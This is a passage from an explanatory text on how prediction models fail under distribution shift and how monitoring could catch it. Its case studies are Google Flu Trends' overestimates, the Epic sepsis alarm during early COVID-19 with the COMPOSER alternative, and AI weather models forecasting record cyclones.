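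Cook and colleagues found direct evidence of this kind of problem during the 2009 pandemic. Searches for "symptoms of flu" kept tracking the official figures throughout, while "symptoms of bronchitis" and "symptoms of pneumonia" gave estimates that were much too low. The same volume of these searches now went with more illness, which is concept drift. The cause is less certain. Cook and colleagues suggest that people may use different words when they catch flu in summer, and that patients with mild symptoms went to the doctor more readily in the first weeks of the pandemic, which would have raised the official figures. A model that partly detects winter would miss a summer epidemic, but that doesn't explain why a later model overestimated flu for two years.

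Copeland and colleagues at Google hypothesised that news about flu had caused the overestimates by leading worried people who were not ill to search for information. New York State, for example, had declared a public health emergency over flu in January 2013. They knew that publicity could affect the model. When the *New York Times* printed one of its queries in 2008, searches for it rose immediately. They also showed that news coverage of flu and the model's errors had risen together in the winter of 2012–2013.

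Lazer and colleagues doubt that this was the main cause. In the first week of 2012, a year before the surge in coverage, the estimate was already about 65% too high. They also point out that the 2009 model had performed well during the bird flu scare of 2005–2006 and during swine flu, both of which were heavily covered in the news. This second argument is less convincing, because the model's training data included the bird flu winter and the first months of swine flu, so one would expect it to fit them. Its good performance on new data in autumn 2009, when swine flu was still in the news, is better evidence that it could handle heavy coverage.

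They themselves suspected Google's changes to its search engine. Google reported in June 2011 that it had started suggesting related searches, and it reported in February 2012 that it had started listing possible diagnoses for people who searched for symptoms such as fever or cough. Someone who looked up flu might now click on a suggested search for flu treatments, which would raise Q even though nobody else had fallen ill. The run of overestimates began two months after the first announcement. The 2009 revision may have made the overestimates worse by giving so much weight to searches about symptoms.

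Lazer's group calls this a "blue team" problem, because Google changed its own service for business reasons and so changed the data the service produced. The group's examples of "red team" manipulation by outsiders include a political campaign trying to make its candidate trend on Twitter. It saw no sign of such manipulation in Google Flu Trends. Nobody at Google was trying to spoil the flu estimates, so a failure caused by its changes would still be accidental.

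The evidence for the blue team explanation is circumstantial. Using a public Google tool, the group found that searches for flu treatments, and for how to tell flu from a cold, rose and fell with the model's errors. But people frightened by the news might make the same searches. Google could have distinguished between the two explanations by withholding the suggestions from a random sample of users, but outsiders could not run that experiment. They also did not know which queries the model used, because Google kept the list secret to prevent publicity from distorting the model's estimates. This secrecy made it much harder for them to find out what had gone wrong.

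The error may have had several causes. In one of Google's own experiments, Copeland and colleagues retrained the model on data from 2003 to 2012 and applied it to the following winter. Retraining lowered the estimate for the week of 13 January from 10.56% to 8.21%, removing about two-fifths of the error. Slow changes already present in the 2012 data could account for that part. A different type of model, which gave each query its own weight, lowered the estimate to 5.82%, though the engineers were trying out methods after seeing the errors they wanted to fix.

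### What the official figures could have revealed

Google could have noticed the problem without knowing its cause. Within about two weeks, the CDC supplied an official figure that served as a label for each national estimate, which is rare for machine learning systems. Subtracting the official figure from the estimate gives that week's residual. If a model uses all the available information, its residuals should be small, average about zero and follow no pattern. Google's residuals were autocorrelated, meaning that the error in one week helped to predict the error in the next.

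Even a simple alarm set to go off after twelve straight overestimates would have worked. The 8 weeks without an overestimate can split the other 100 into at most nine unbroken runs, so at least one run lasted twelve weeks or more. If high and low errors were equally likely and independent, the chance of overestimating in all of any given twelve weeks would be 1 in 4,096. A real monitor would need a more carefully chosen limit, because flu levels change slowly and even a good model's errors tend to persist for a few weeks. It should also ignore errors too small to matter, such as a steady excess of 0.05 points.

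The same residuals can correct the estimate. Suppose that official figures arrive two weeks late and someone subtracts the latest known error from each new estimate. For the week of 20 January 2013, the latest known error was 5.78 points, from the week of 6 January. The corrected estimate is 9.41 − 5.78 = 3.63%, 0.59 points below the official figure. The method does worse while errors are growing, because the latest known error is then too small. For the week of 6 January, it would have subtracted only 1.83 points, leaving an estimate of 8.28% when the official figure was 4.33%.

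Lazer and colleagues used a regression that learns how much weight to give to each piece of information:

F(t) = α + β₁G(t) + β₂F(t−2) + β₃[G(t−2) − F(t−2)] + β₄[G(t−3) − F(t−3)] + s(t)

F(t) is the official figure for week t, G(t) is Google's estimate and s(t) is an adjustment for the time of year. The terms in square brackets are the residuals from two and three weeks earlier. In the group's analysis of the weeks up to September 2013, Google's estimates were off by 0.49 percentage points on average. A forecast that used earlier official figures and the time of year, without search data, was off by 0.31 points, and the combined model was off by 0.23.

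An even simpler rule also beat Google. Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues (2022), in *Transparent modeling of influenza incidence*, predicted that each week's figure would equal the CDC's figure for the week before. From March 2007 to August 2015, this rule had an average error of 0.20 points, compared with 0.38 for Google Flu Trends. Using the rule means waiting until Friday, when the CDC publishes the previous week's figure. Ben Taieb and Taylor, in *On big data models for infectious disease forecasting*, object that the comparison covers a single series and few rival methods, and that the rule doesn't show how uncertain its forecasts are. Katsikopoulos and colleagues also report that the rule was closer than Google in most weeks in all ten US regions. But the rule cannot show a rise before the CDC does, and early warning was the reason for using searches.

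These comparisons also make the official data look somewhat more useful than it was at the time. The CDC revises its figures for weeks as late reports come in, and Kandula and Shaman (2019), in *Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends*, argue that a fair test should give forecasters only the numbers available at the time. When Katsikopoulos and colleagues did this, the average error of their rule rose to 0.27 points and Google's to 0.42, so their rule was still more accurate.

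Kandula and Shaman also show that the searches still contained useful information. They corrected Google's estimates with a model that used the previous three weeks of official and Google figures. Outside the 2012–2013 season, this cut the mean squared error by 44%, to below that of the CDC's first estimates. In 2012–2013 it cut the error by 89%, although the CDC's first estimates were still more accurate. *Adaptive nowcasting of influenza outbreaks using Google searches* reports a similar benefit from a continually refitted model. Adding Google's estimates to past official figures reduced the average error by 16% to 53%, depending on how much past data each refit used. Later systems work similarly. ARGO, which *Improved Real-Time Influenza Surveillance* applies to eight Latin American countries, recalibrates every week on the latest official data.

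However, the residual check would have come too late for the first weeks of swine flu, when early warning mattered most. It also works only where official figures exist. The CDC did not publish state figures at the time, and when Kandula and Shaman later obtained them, they found that Google's errors were much larger for states than for the regions around them. Nobody could have run the check in places without good official figures, where search data would be most valuable.

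### Why the error lasted

Google measured success in ways that hid the problem. Correlation shows whether two series rise and fall together, but not whether they are at the same level. Katsikopoulos and colleagues point out that predictions of 2, 3, 4 and 5 correlate perfectly with true values of 12, 13, 14 and 15. Olson and colleagues still found a national R² (the square of the correlation) of 0.90 for 2012–2013, when Google's estimates were at their worst, and an R² of 0.91 for the spring wave of 2009, which the original model missed almost completely. Cook and colleagues found a much lower correlation for that wave, but they used slightly different dates and left out two weeks of intense news coverage, which shows how much the measure depends on the choice of weeks.

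Copeland and colleagues also judged errors in percentage points. The error in the first week of 2012 was already 65% of the official figure, but because there was little flu, it was only 1.13 points and looks minor beside the 6.04 points of the following winter.

Google monitored the searches but not the model's residuals. The monitor removed sudden jumps in queries, because engineers had learned by 2008 that spikes caused by news usually last three to seven days. Copeland and colleagues admit that it did not allow for search volume that stayed high for a whole season.

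In 2011 Cook and colleagues wrote that Google would update the model every year. Copeland and colleagues explain that it did not, because the 2009 model had "performed quite well" in the years that followed. Their retraining experiment suggests that an annual update would have helped in 2013 but still left the estimate far too high.

Outsiders who noticed problems had trouble reporting them. Lazer and colleagues found that a file of past estimates on Google's website was labelled as coming from the 2009 model but came from the 2008 one. The feedback form led to a notice that Google could not reply, and they found no working address for any of the engineers.

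Google changed the model again in 2013 to reduce the influence of news coverage and give each query its own weight. The estimates fell but were still too high in 23 of the next 31 weeks. The estimated seasonal peak was about 30% too high, and the errors were still autocorrelated. Google revised the model once more in August 2014. That version ran for only one season, in which Kandula and Shaman found no marked improvement, and Google then closed the service without giving a reason.

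## A hospital sepsis alarm in the first weeks of COVID-19

Sepsis is a reaction to infection in which the body damages its own organs. About one in three patients who die in a US hospital has it, and early treatment saves lives. A hospital that uses software to warn of sepsis has no official figure to check the warnings against, whereas Google had one for each flu estimate within about two weeks. Doctors often cannot tell whether a patient has sepsis until afterwards, and experts disagree about which cases count as sepsis.

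Hundreds of American hospitals were using an alarm called the Epic Sepsis Model when COVID-19 patients began to arrive in spring 2020. Nurses at the University of Michigan reported too many alerts, and in April the hospital switched them off. A well-known study also found the model inaccurate, but it used patients from 2018 and 2019, so its results don't show any effect of the pandemic.

### The score and the threshold

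More than half of US hospitals use electronic health records made by Epic Systems. The first version of its sepsis model is a logistic regression, which adds up weighted items from a patient's record, such as age, laboratory results and medications, and turns the total into a probability. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*, Epic developed the model on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015.

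The software recalculates each patient's score, from 0 to 100, every 15 minutes. In the University of Michigan's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*, Karandeep Singh, who headed the Michigan committee that oversees clinical AI, explains that the score is meant to be the patient's percentage chance of developing sepsis within six hours. Michigan sent an alert at a score of 6, and many other hospitals used 5 or 6. Even if the scores were perfectly accurate, 94 of every 100 patients with a score of 6 would not develop sepsis in that time. Hospitals accept many false alarms because a missed case can be fatal.

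A reasonable specification would require the alarm to detect most sepsis cases before the staff do and to go off rarely enough for nurses to respond to every alert.

### Inaccurate before the pandemic

Researchers at Michigan tested the model on 38,455 stays by 27,697 adults in the university's hospitals from December 2018 to October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 stays, or 7%. The results below use an alert threshold of 6.

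| | Sepsis | No sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 |

The model missed 67% of the sepsis cases, and 88% of its alerts were false. Only 183 of the hospital stays it flagged involved sepsis that doctors had not treated promptly with antibiotics.

The researchers also calculated the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUROC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than chance. The Epic model had an AUROC of 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83.

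Singh explains the gap in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic had used billing codes to decide which patients had sepsis, although billing practices vary between hospitals. It had also dated the onset of sepsis to the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory work. A model can do well on such a test by detecting that doctors are already worried, and the first version used antibiotics as an input. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a later study in which the model did no better than chance when researchers kept only data from before patients received any treatment or tests for sepsis.

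The main problem was probably the labels. Epic had measured how well the model agreed with doctors, whereas hospitals wanted it to warn doctors before they noticed sepsis themselves. Drift may have contributed, since the training data were several years old and came from other hospitals, but the Michigan test could not separate the two causes.

Epic disputed the findings. Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that the company argued a higher threshold would suit physicians and nurses. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms but raised the share of missed cases above 67%. The AUROC, which does not depend on any one threshold, was also low.

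In *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024) studied 145,885 visits to two Houston emergency departments in 2023. They used a threshold of 6, which they describe as Epic's recommendation. The model's sensitivity was 14.7% when they counted only sepsis that began within six hours of an alert. Among all patients who had both sepsis and an alert, half of the alerts came after the sepsis had begun.

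AUROCs in outside tests of the first version ranged from 0.47 to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. Differences between hospitals' patients may explain part of this variation. In a study of nine hospitals described in Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, the model did worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses. Sepsis may be harder to detect when many patients are already very ill.

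### The alerts of April 2020

*Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) examined whether the Michigan nurses' reports matched a real rise in alerts. The researchers collected scores from November 2019 to April 2020 at 24 hospitals in four health systems, in Michigan, New York, Massachusetts and Missouri. They aligned the hospitals' records by the date of the first COVID-19 case, used an alert threshold of 6 at every hospital, and counted at most one alert per patient per day.

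From three weeks before the first case to three weeks after it, the number of patients in the hospitals fell by 35%, from 10,159 to 6,634, while daily alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363. The share of patients who triggered an alert rose from about 9% to 21%. This share generally rose at the larger hospitals and varied more at the smaller ones.

Some of this increase would have occurred even if the model and the disease had stayed the same, because hospitals had cancelled planned operations and many of their healthier patients were missing. If none of those missing patients would have triggered an alert, the original 953 alerts divided among 6,634 patients would give a rate of 14.4%. The fall in patient numbers can therefore explain at most 5 of the 11 percentage points, and it cannot explain the 410 extra alerts a day, which point to a change in the patients who were there.

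Those patients were sicker. Wong and colleagues note that in the first wave more than a quarter of patients admitted with COVID-19 needed transfer to intensive care or died. If they were also more likely to develop sepsis, the model may have been right to flag more of them, and the change would be covariate shift.

Finlayson, Subbaswamy, Singh and colleagues give a different account in their letter *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (2021). They call the alerts spurious and argue that the pandemic had fundamentally changed the relation between fever and bacterial sepsis. Such concept drift is plausible, but the 24-hospital study cannot confirm it because Wong and colleagues did not measure the alerts' accuracy.

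Even accurate alerts might not have been useful. Severe COVID-19 can cause the kind of organ damage that defines sepsis, which does not have to be bacterial. But many hospitals had designed their response to an alert around bacterial sepsis. An alarm could therefore have met a specification to detect sepsis but violated one to identify patients who needed the hospital's usual sepsis treatment. The requirement that nurses be able to respond to every alert is easier to judge. Singh writes that the number of alerts Michigan nurses reported "felt untenable".

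To find out whether the alerts had become less accurate, doctors would have had to review a sample of them, possibly hundreds, and few hospitals had doctors to spare for that in April 2020. If the share of true alerts had fallen from 12% to 6%, for example, doctors would have needed to review about 350 alerts from before the change and 350 from after it to have an 80% chance of detecting the fall at the usual 5% significance level.

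### What a control chart would have shown

The operator can count alerts without labels. A control chart, a simple monitor common in factories, compares each new measurement with normal variation. The operator calculates the mean and standard deviation over a period of ordinary operation and sets a limit, usually three standard deviations from the mean. A measurement beyond the limit triggers an investigation.

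Wong and colleagues published enough weekly figures to draw one. Each week is numbered by the day it begins, with day 0 as the day of the first COVID-19 case.

| Week beginning | Patients | Alerts per day | Alerts as a share of patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days −56 to 0 (nine-week average) | 10,153 | 921 | 9.1% |
| Day 7 | 8,593 | 911 | 10.6% |
| Day 14 | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15.2% |
| Day 21 | 6,634 | 1,363 | 20.5% |
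| Day 28 | 6,475 | 1,478 | 22.8% |
| Day 35 | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23.0% |

Over the first nine weeks, the alert rate averaged 9.07% with a standard deviation of 0.42 percentage points, which puts the limit at about 10.3%. The rate reached 10.6% the next week, so the chart would have raised an alarm at the end of that week, 14 days after the first case. Michigan paused its alerts three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 hospitalisation, so the chart might have given a warning one or two weeks earlier.

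The number of alerts would have been a worse signal than the rate. In the week beginning on day 7, there were 911 alerts a day, slightly fewer than usual, because the hospitals were emptying as the rate rose. A chart of the count would have had a limit of about 1,039, which the count barely exceeded a week later, at 1,042.

This comparison overstates how well the chart would have worked at the time, because it uses data assembled afterwards from 24 hospitals, and pooling smooths out chance variation. An average hospital in the group had about 410 patients, so few that chance alone would make its weekly rate vary by about 0.5 points, even if every patient's alert on every day were independent. Adding this to the variation that the hospitals shared raises the limit to about 11.1%, and a rate of 10.6% no longer crosses it. The chart at such a hospital would not have raised an alarm until the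 following week's rate of 15.2%, at about day 21.

Lining up the hospitals by their first case also makes the rise look sharper than it would on a chart of the same hospitals by calendar week. And nine weeks is a short baseline. If the rate varies normally and the true mean and standard deviation are known, a week will exceed the upper limit by chance about once in 740 weeks. With both estimated from nine weeks, the figure is closer to once in 90. Nine weeks of winter also reveal little about how much the rate normally changes between seasons. (Formal sequential tests, which add up evidence over time, are better suited to small, steady changes.)

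Even a perfectly timed alarm would have shown only that alerts had become more frequent, which would also have happened if the wards had filled with patients who really had sepsis. A nurse who responds to an alert, however, can see whether it makes sense for that patient. Finlayson and colleagues recommend that, in addition to monitoring the model automatically, hospitals make such problems easy to report and tell whoever reports one what happened next.

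The chart would not have detected the earlier failure. The model missed two-thirds of sepsis cases in 2018 and 2019, but a stable alert rate would have looked normal, because the chart detects only departures from a baseline and that baseline already reflected the model's poor performance.

A weekly limit can also fail to catch slow drift. Guo, Pfohl and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness*, trained sepsis models on intensive-care patients from 2008 to 2010 at a Boston hospital and tested them on later patients. On patients from 2017–2019, their AUROC was 0.090 lower than that of models trained on patients from those years. In a group of 100 patients, 11 with sepsis, the old model would miss about one more case than it had at the start. A loss spread over nearly a decade might never cross the weekly limit, particularly if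 the hospital recalculated its baseline each year. Guo and colleagues also tried several training methods designed to withstand such changes, but none was reliably better than ordinary training on the same years.

### A second version, with a different threshold at each hospital

Epic released a second version of the model in 2022. It combines many decision trees, and each health system can tune it to its own past patients. Epic reported that 95 organisations, with 731 hospitals, were using it by August 2025, and more than 100 still used the first version.

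In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested the updated model on 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems between 2023 and 2025. The first version ran silently, so they could compare the two on the same patients. The updated version did better at every site, with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first.

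To compare the sites, the researchers found the score at which the model detected 60% of sepsis cases in each.

| Site | Score for 60% sensitivity | AUROC | Specificity | Share of alerts that are true | Patients with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 14 | 0.82 | 83% | 13% | 4.1% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 29 | 0.85 | 88% | 26% | 6.4% |
| Emory Healthcare, Georgia | 37 | 0.90 | 94% | 25% | 3.5% |
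| MetroHealth, Ohio | 35 | 0.92 | 96% | 20% | 1.8% |

The same score means different things at different hospitals. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have detected fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases, and probably far fewer. Emory would have detected more than 60% with Michigan's threshold of 14, but would also have had more false alarms. Tuning the model locally does not remove this problem and may add to it, because each site then has a slightly different model. Every hospital needs to choose its threshold using data from its own patients.

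A threshold can go out of date for the same reason. A hospital's patients in April 2020 may have differed from its January patients as much as patients at two different hospitals do, so a threshold chosen in January may not have been right for the April patients.

Specificity was much higher at MetroHealth than at Oregon, but a smaller share of MetroHealth's alerts were true because sepsis was less common among its patients. The invented hospital example shows the same effect.

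The sensitivity figures leave out some of the patients who most needed an alarm. Epic advises against relying on scores from the first hour of a visit unless a blood count is available, so the researchers excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria in that hour and had no blood count. These patients made up 30.1% of sepsis cases at Michigan and 9.8% at Emory. Counting them as missed would lower a sensitivity of 60% to about 42% at Michigan and 54% at Emory.

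The alerts could also influence the labels used to evaluate them. Wong and colleagues used the Sepsis-3 definition, which requires organ dysfunction and a suspected infection, and they inferred suspected infection from orders for cultures and antibiotics. An alert could prompt a doctor to order both, which would make the alert look correct. The researchers found that the recorded rate of sepsis had not changed after the new version arrived, which makes a large effect less likely.

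A study at Mass General Brigham in Massachusetts avoided the problem by hiding the scores from clinicians. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran the second version of the model on 198,494 encounters from March to August 2024 and compared three official definitions of sepsis. The AUROC was 0.89 under Sepsis-3, with 5,832 cases; 0.85 under a definition for public health surveillance, with 3,881; and 0.94 under one for hospital quality reporting, with 2,366. A hospital that changed its definition would therefore measure a different accuracy even if its patients and the model's scores stayed the same.

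Thresholds also varied within this one health system. The score that best balanced missed cases against false alarms was 9 for all encounters, but 18 for patients admitted from the emergency department. Dutta and colleagues also calculated accuracy week by week to look for drift, and found none. This is good evidence that accuracy didn't drift during the months they studied, but those months included no shock like that of spring 2020.

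The new version seems to depend less on doctors' suspicions than the old one. When Dutta and colleagues used only scores from before doctors ordered blood cultures or antibiotics, accuracy under Sepsis-3 did not fall. But when they used only scores from before the first order for lactate, a blood test that doctors often use when they suspect sepsis, the AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.75. Some of the model's apparent ability to predict sepsis may still come from what doctors already know.

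### A model that can decline to give a score

The Epic model gives every patient a score, however unusual the patient is. COMPOSER, a neural network developed at the University of California San Diego, instead detects patients unlike those in its training data and withholds its prediction. Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues (2021) describe it in *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say "I don't know"*.

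Every hour, the network condenses a patient's vital signs, laboratory results and other data into a short list of numbers, giving less weight to old measurements. It then compares this list with two stored sets of examples from the training data, one from patients with sepsis and one from patients without it. For each set of M examples, it calculates

p = (number of stored examples at least as unusual as the new patient) / M.

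"Unusual" here means dissimilar, on average, to the rest of the set. If a set has 1,000 examples and only 30 are at least as unusual as the new patient, p is 0.03. When p is 0.05 or lower for both sets, COMPOSER marks the patient as indeterminate for that hour and gives no score. Otherwise, another part of the network estimates the risk of sepsis. The method is a form of conformal prediction, a family of statistical techniques that measure how well a new case fits with earlier ones.

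Shashikumar and colleagues trained and tested COMPOSER on data from 515,720 patients at San Diego and Emory. Its AUROC was between 0.925 and 0.953 across the intensive-care and emergency groups. In Emory's intensive-care units, COMPOSER raised 0.043 false alarms per patient per hour, while an ordinary neural network with the same inputs raised 0.296. In a 20-bed unit, that is about one false alarm an hour from COMPOSER and six from the ordinary network.

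These AUROC figures aren't comparable with those for the Epic models, because the researchers silenced the system for six hours after each alarm and counted alarms from 4 to 48 hours before sepsis as correct. Measured this way, Epic's commercial alert had an AUROC of 0.889 in San Diego's intensive-care units, far above the 0.63 its first version had in the Michigan test.

Some of the drop in false alarms occurs because COMPOSER gives no score to readings it marks as indeterminate, and a reading without a score cannot trigger an alarm. It marked about 20% of the hourly readings from patients without sepsis as indeterminate, and 8% of those from patients with sepsis. This rarely ruled out a timely alarm for a patient with sepsis, since typically only about 1% of these patients were indeterminate throughout the period when a warning would have been useful.

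With a cut-off of 0.05, COMPOSER should reject at most about 5% of familiar patients if its stored examples are a random sample of the training data. It rejected at least 14% of readings in every group, including at the hospital that supplied its training data. The developers had chosen the stored examples partly for the completeness of their data and for how well the network classified them, so ordinary patients with gaps in their records can look unfamiliar. A hospital would need to measure its own normal rate of indeterminate readings before it could recognise an abnormal rate.

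Shashikumar and colleagues suggest tracking that rate weekly or monthly and reviewing the model when it changes. In spring 2020, this might have given an earlier or more specific signal than the number of alerts. Their study can't show whether it would have, because its test data end in February 2020, just before hospitals filled with COVID-19 patients. The method also compares only inputs, so it cannot detect concept drift among patients whose inputs look familiar. If a COVID-19 patient's fever, fast breathing and failing organs closely resembled those of stored patients with bacterial sepsis, COMPOSER would have given a score as usual.

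Two emergency departments in San Diego later used COMPOSER to alert nurses. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) compared 5,065 patients with sepsis from before COMPOSER was introduced with 1,152 from the five months after. In-hospital mortality in the later group was 9.5%, which was 17% lower in relative terms than the 11.4% a statistical model predicted without COMPOSER.

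That is encouraging, but the study was not randomised and had no comparison group from the same months. Mortality before the change was 10.3%, so more than half of the estimated benefit comes from the prediction that deaths would otherwise have increased. The reduction was statistically significant at only one of the two sites. The study also tested the whole system, so it can't show how much the indeterminate label contributed.

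*Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* describes a successor to COMPOSER that adds a language model for patients whose COMPOSER score leaves the diagnosis uncertain. The language model assesses 19 possible conditions, including severe sepsis and illnesses that resemble it. The list now includes COVID-19, which could help in another wave of the disease, but no such list would have included it in early 2020.

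## Weather models and storms stronger than any in their training data

The test data for COMPOSER ended just before COVID-19 patients arrived, so researchers could not use them to learn how the system would handle a new disease. Weather researchers can test how a model handles storms stronger than any it was trained on by removing every strong storm from its training data, retraining it, and comparing its forecasts of strong storms with what happened.

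Weather models may fail on grey swans, which are weather events that are physically possible but missing from the historical record. A storm stronger than any in the training data is a case of covariate shift, because the laws of physics have not changed. A reasonable specification would require the model to forecast a storm's exceptional strength early enough for people to leave.

### How an AI weather model makes a forecast

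A traditional weather model solves equations for the motion, heat and moisture of the air. An AI weather model learns from past weather instead. Its training data usually come from ERA5, a reconstruction of past global weather that the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) produces by fitting a physics-based model to old observations. Each ERA5 snapshot describes the atmosphere at grid points about 28 km apart.

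Engineers give a neural network one snapshot and train it to produce the one from six hours later:

x(t + 6 hours) = M(x(t)),

where x is the state of the atmosphere and M is the network. To forecast further ahead, they feed the network's output back in as its next input, so a five-day forecast takes 20 steps. This is 10,000 to 100,000 times faster than running a traditional model.

No equation in this procedure describes how a storm strengthens. The network might still learn the relevant physics well enough from moderate storms to forecast stronger ones.

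### Training without strong cyclones

Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested that possibility in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* Tropical cyclones, called hurricanes in the Atlantic and typhoons in the western Pacific, are rated from Category 1 to Category 5 by wind speed, and their central pressure falls as they strengthen. The researchers used five versions of the ERA5 data for 1979–2015 to train FourCastNet, an AI weather model with 20 atmospheric variables.

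| Training set | What the researchers removed |
|---|---|
| Full | Nothing |
| noTC | Every snapshot with a pressure below 988 hPa anywhere in the tropics |
| Rand | The same number of snapshots, chosen at random from those without strong tropical cyclones |
| noWP | Snapshots with a pressure below 988 hPa in the tropical western Pacific |
| noNA | Snapshots with a pressure below 988 hPa in the tropical North Atlantic |

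The limit of 988 hPa roughly separates Category 3–5 cyclones from weaker ones in ERA5. Real storms of that strength have lower pressures, but ERA5's coarse grid smooths out their centres. Removing a cyclone meant removing the whole global snapshot that contained it, so the noTC set lost a quarter of its data. The Rand set tests whether a smaller training set does harm by itself.

Sun and colleagues trained 25 networks, five on each training set, using different random starting values. They tested the networks on 20 Category 5 cyclones from 2018–2023, which they defined as storms that stayed below 970 hPa in ERA5 for at least 12 hours. They ran each network from 51 slightly different estimates of the initial weather for each storm, so each training set produced 5,100 forecasts from any given stage of the storms.

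One of the test storms was Hurricane Lee, whose winds increased by 85 mph in 24 hours in September 2023. The Full and Rand networks forecast this strengthening fairly well, though about a day late, and almost all of their forecasts showed the storm's pressure falling below 970 hPa. Every noTC forecast showed Lee weakening from the start and then slowly recovering, and none showed its pressure falling below 980 hPa within five days.

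The other storms followed the same pattern. When forecasts began a day before a storm reached 988 hPa, the noTC networks predicted its intensification with some success for about a day. The predicted intensification then slowed sharply, and the typical forecast barely passed 980 hPa. When forecasts began a day after the storm had passed 988 hPa, the noTC networks predicted that it would weaken. The Full and Rand networks also predicted storms that were somewhat too weak, but they performed about as well as each other, so the size of the training set can't explain the noTC failure.

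The usual scores did not reveal this, because the Full, Rand and noTC networks performed similarly on global weather, tropical weather and Category 1–2 cyclones. The noTC networks even forecast the paths of Category 5 cyclones about as well as the Full networks did, because a storm's path depends mainly on large-scale winds that are not rare.

The noTC forecasts failed silently, showing a believable, moderate storm with a spread that did not reach the true outcome. In a few, the pressure did fall to 970 hPa, but only because the calculation had become unstable and was about to break down.

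The researchers tested only one model, which they chose because it was available for training and took much less computing power to train than newer ones. They expect the result to hold for other models that learn in the same way. The gap between the training data and the test storms was also unusually wide, since the training data stopped at 988 hPa and every test storm went below 970 hPa. A real storm that breaks a record may break it by much less.

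### Why typhoons helped and mid-latitude storms did not

The noTC training data contained many pressures below 988 hPa, from large mid-latitude storms such as those that cross the North Atlantic in winter. These examples did not help the networks forecast tropical cyclones.

Sun and colleagues attribute this to differences between tropical and mid-latitude storms. A tropical cyclone draws its energy from warm, moist air that rises and releases heat as its water vapour condenses, while a mid-latitude storm draws it from the contrast between warm and cold air. A tropical cyclone's strongest winds also circle close to its centre. In the tropics, wind speed rises markedly as pressure falls below about 1,000 hPa, whereas in the middle latitudes low pressure often occurs with light winds. The network takes in the whole state of the atmosphere, and the combination of values in a strong tropical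 cyclone was new to it, even though each value had occurred somewhere in its training data.

Training on strong cyclones from another tropical ocean helped much more. The noWP networks forecast that every Category 5 typhoon in the western Pacific would intensify, and the noNA networks did the same for Atlantic hurricanes. Many forecasts had pressures well below 970 hPa. For 3 of the 13 western Pacific storms, the noWP networks did about as well as the Full ones. They did worse on the rest, perhaps because they had fewer strong storms to learn from.

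This transfer between oceans surprised the researchers because a network can infer its location from features such as the shape of the land, so it might have learned separate rules for each ocean. The transfer also means that one ocean's storm record is a poor guide to which storms fall outside the range of the training data. A storm with no precedent in the Atlantic may still be within that range if the Pacific has had similar ones.

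### A physical check that failed for good forecasts too

Forecasters might hope to catch bad forecasts by checking whether they obey the laws of physics. Away from the friction of the surface, the winds in a tropical cyclone approximately satisfy gradient-wind balance:

g · ∂Z/∂r = V²/r + fV.

Z is the height of a surface of constant pressure, r is the distance from the storm's centre, V is the speed of the wind around it, g is the acceleration due to gravity and f depends on latitude and the Earth's rotation. The left side is the inward push from the pressure difference. The right side is the sum of the centrifugal and Coriolis forces, which act outwards. At latitude 20° and 50 km from the centre, a wind of 50 metres per second requires the pressure surface to rise about 5 metres for every kilometre from the centre.

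This rule holds at all distances from the centre for the Category 5 cyclones in ERA5. It failed within about 200 km of the centre in forecasts from both the noTC and Full networks, to about the same degree. An alarm based on it would therefore have gone off for the useful forecasts as well as the dangerous ones.

Other models share FourCastNet's problem. Rice University's *AI weather models show promise for hurricane forecasts* describes a study in which Yanmo Weng, Avantika Gori and colleagues simulated about 200 storms with Pangu-Weather and Aurora. Both models departed noticeably from gradient-wind balance near storm centres, although their wind fields often looked realistic.

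Sun and colleagues doubt that forcing a model to obey the balance would solve the problem, because the Full networks forecast strong cyclones much better without obeying it any better. They think it more promising to add strong storms simulated by physics-based models to the training data.

### Record heat, cold and wind

In the cyclone experiment, researchers removed extremes from the training data. *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) examines extremes that were missing because they had not happened yet.

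The researchers divided the world's land, excluding Antarctica, into 244,450 grid cells. For each cell and calendar month, they found the highest and lowest temperatures and the strongest wind in the ERA5 data for 1979–2017, which closely matches the training period of the AI models. Any later value beyond these extremes counted as a record. In 2020 there were 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. Heat records outnumbered cold records by almost five to one, as expected in a warming climate.

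One hot afternoon can break the record in hundreds of neighbouring cells, so the 162,751 records do not each represent a separate heatwave. Some are also less extreme than they sound, because an unusually warm January day counts as a record even if the same temperature is ordinary in April.

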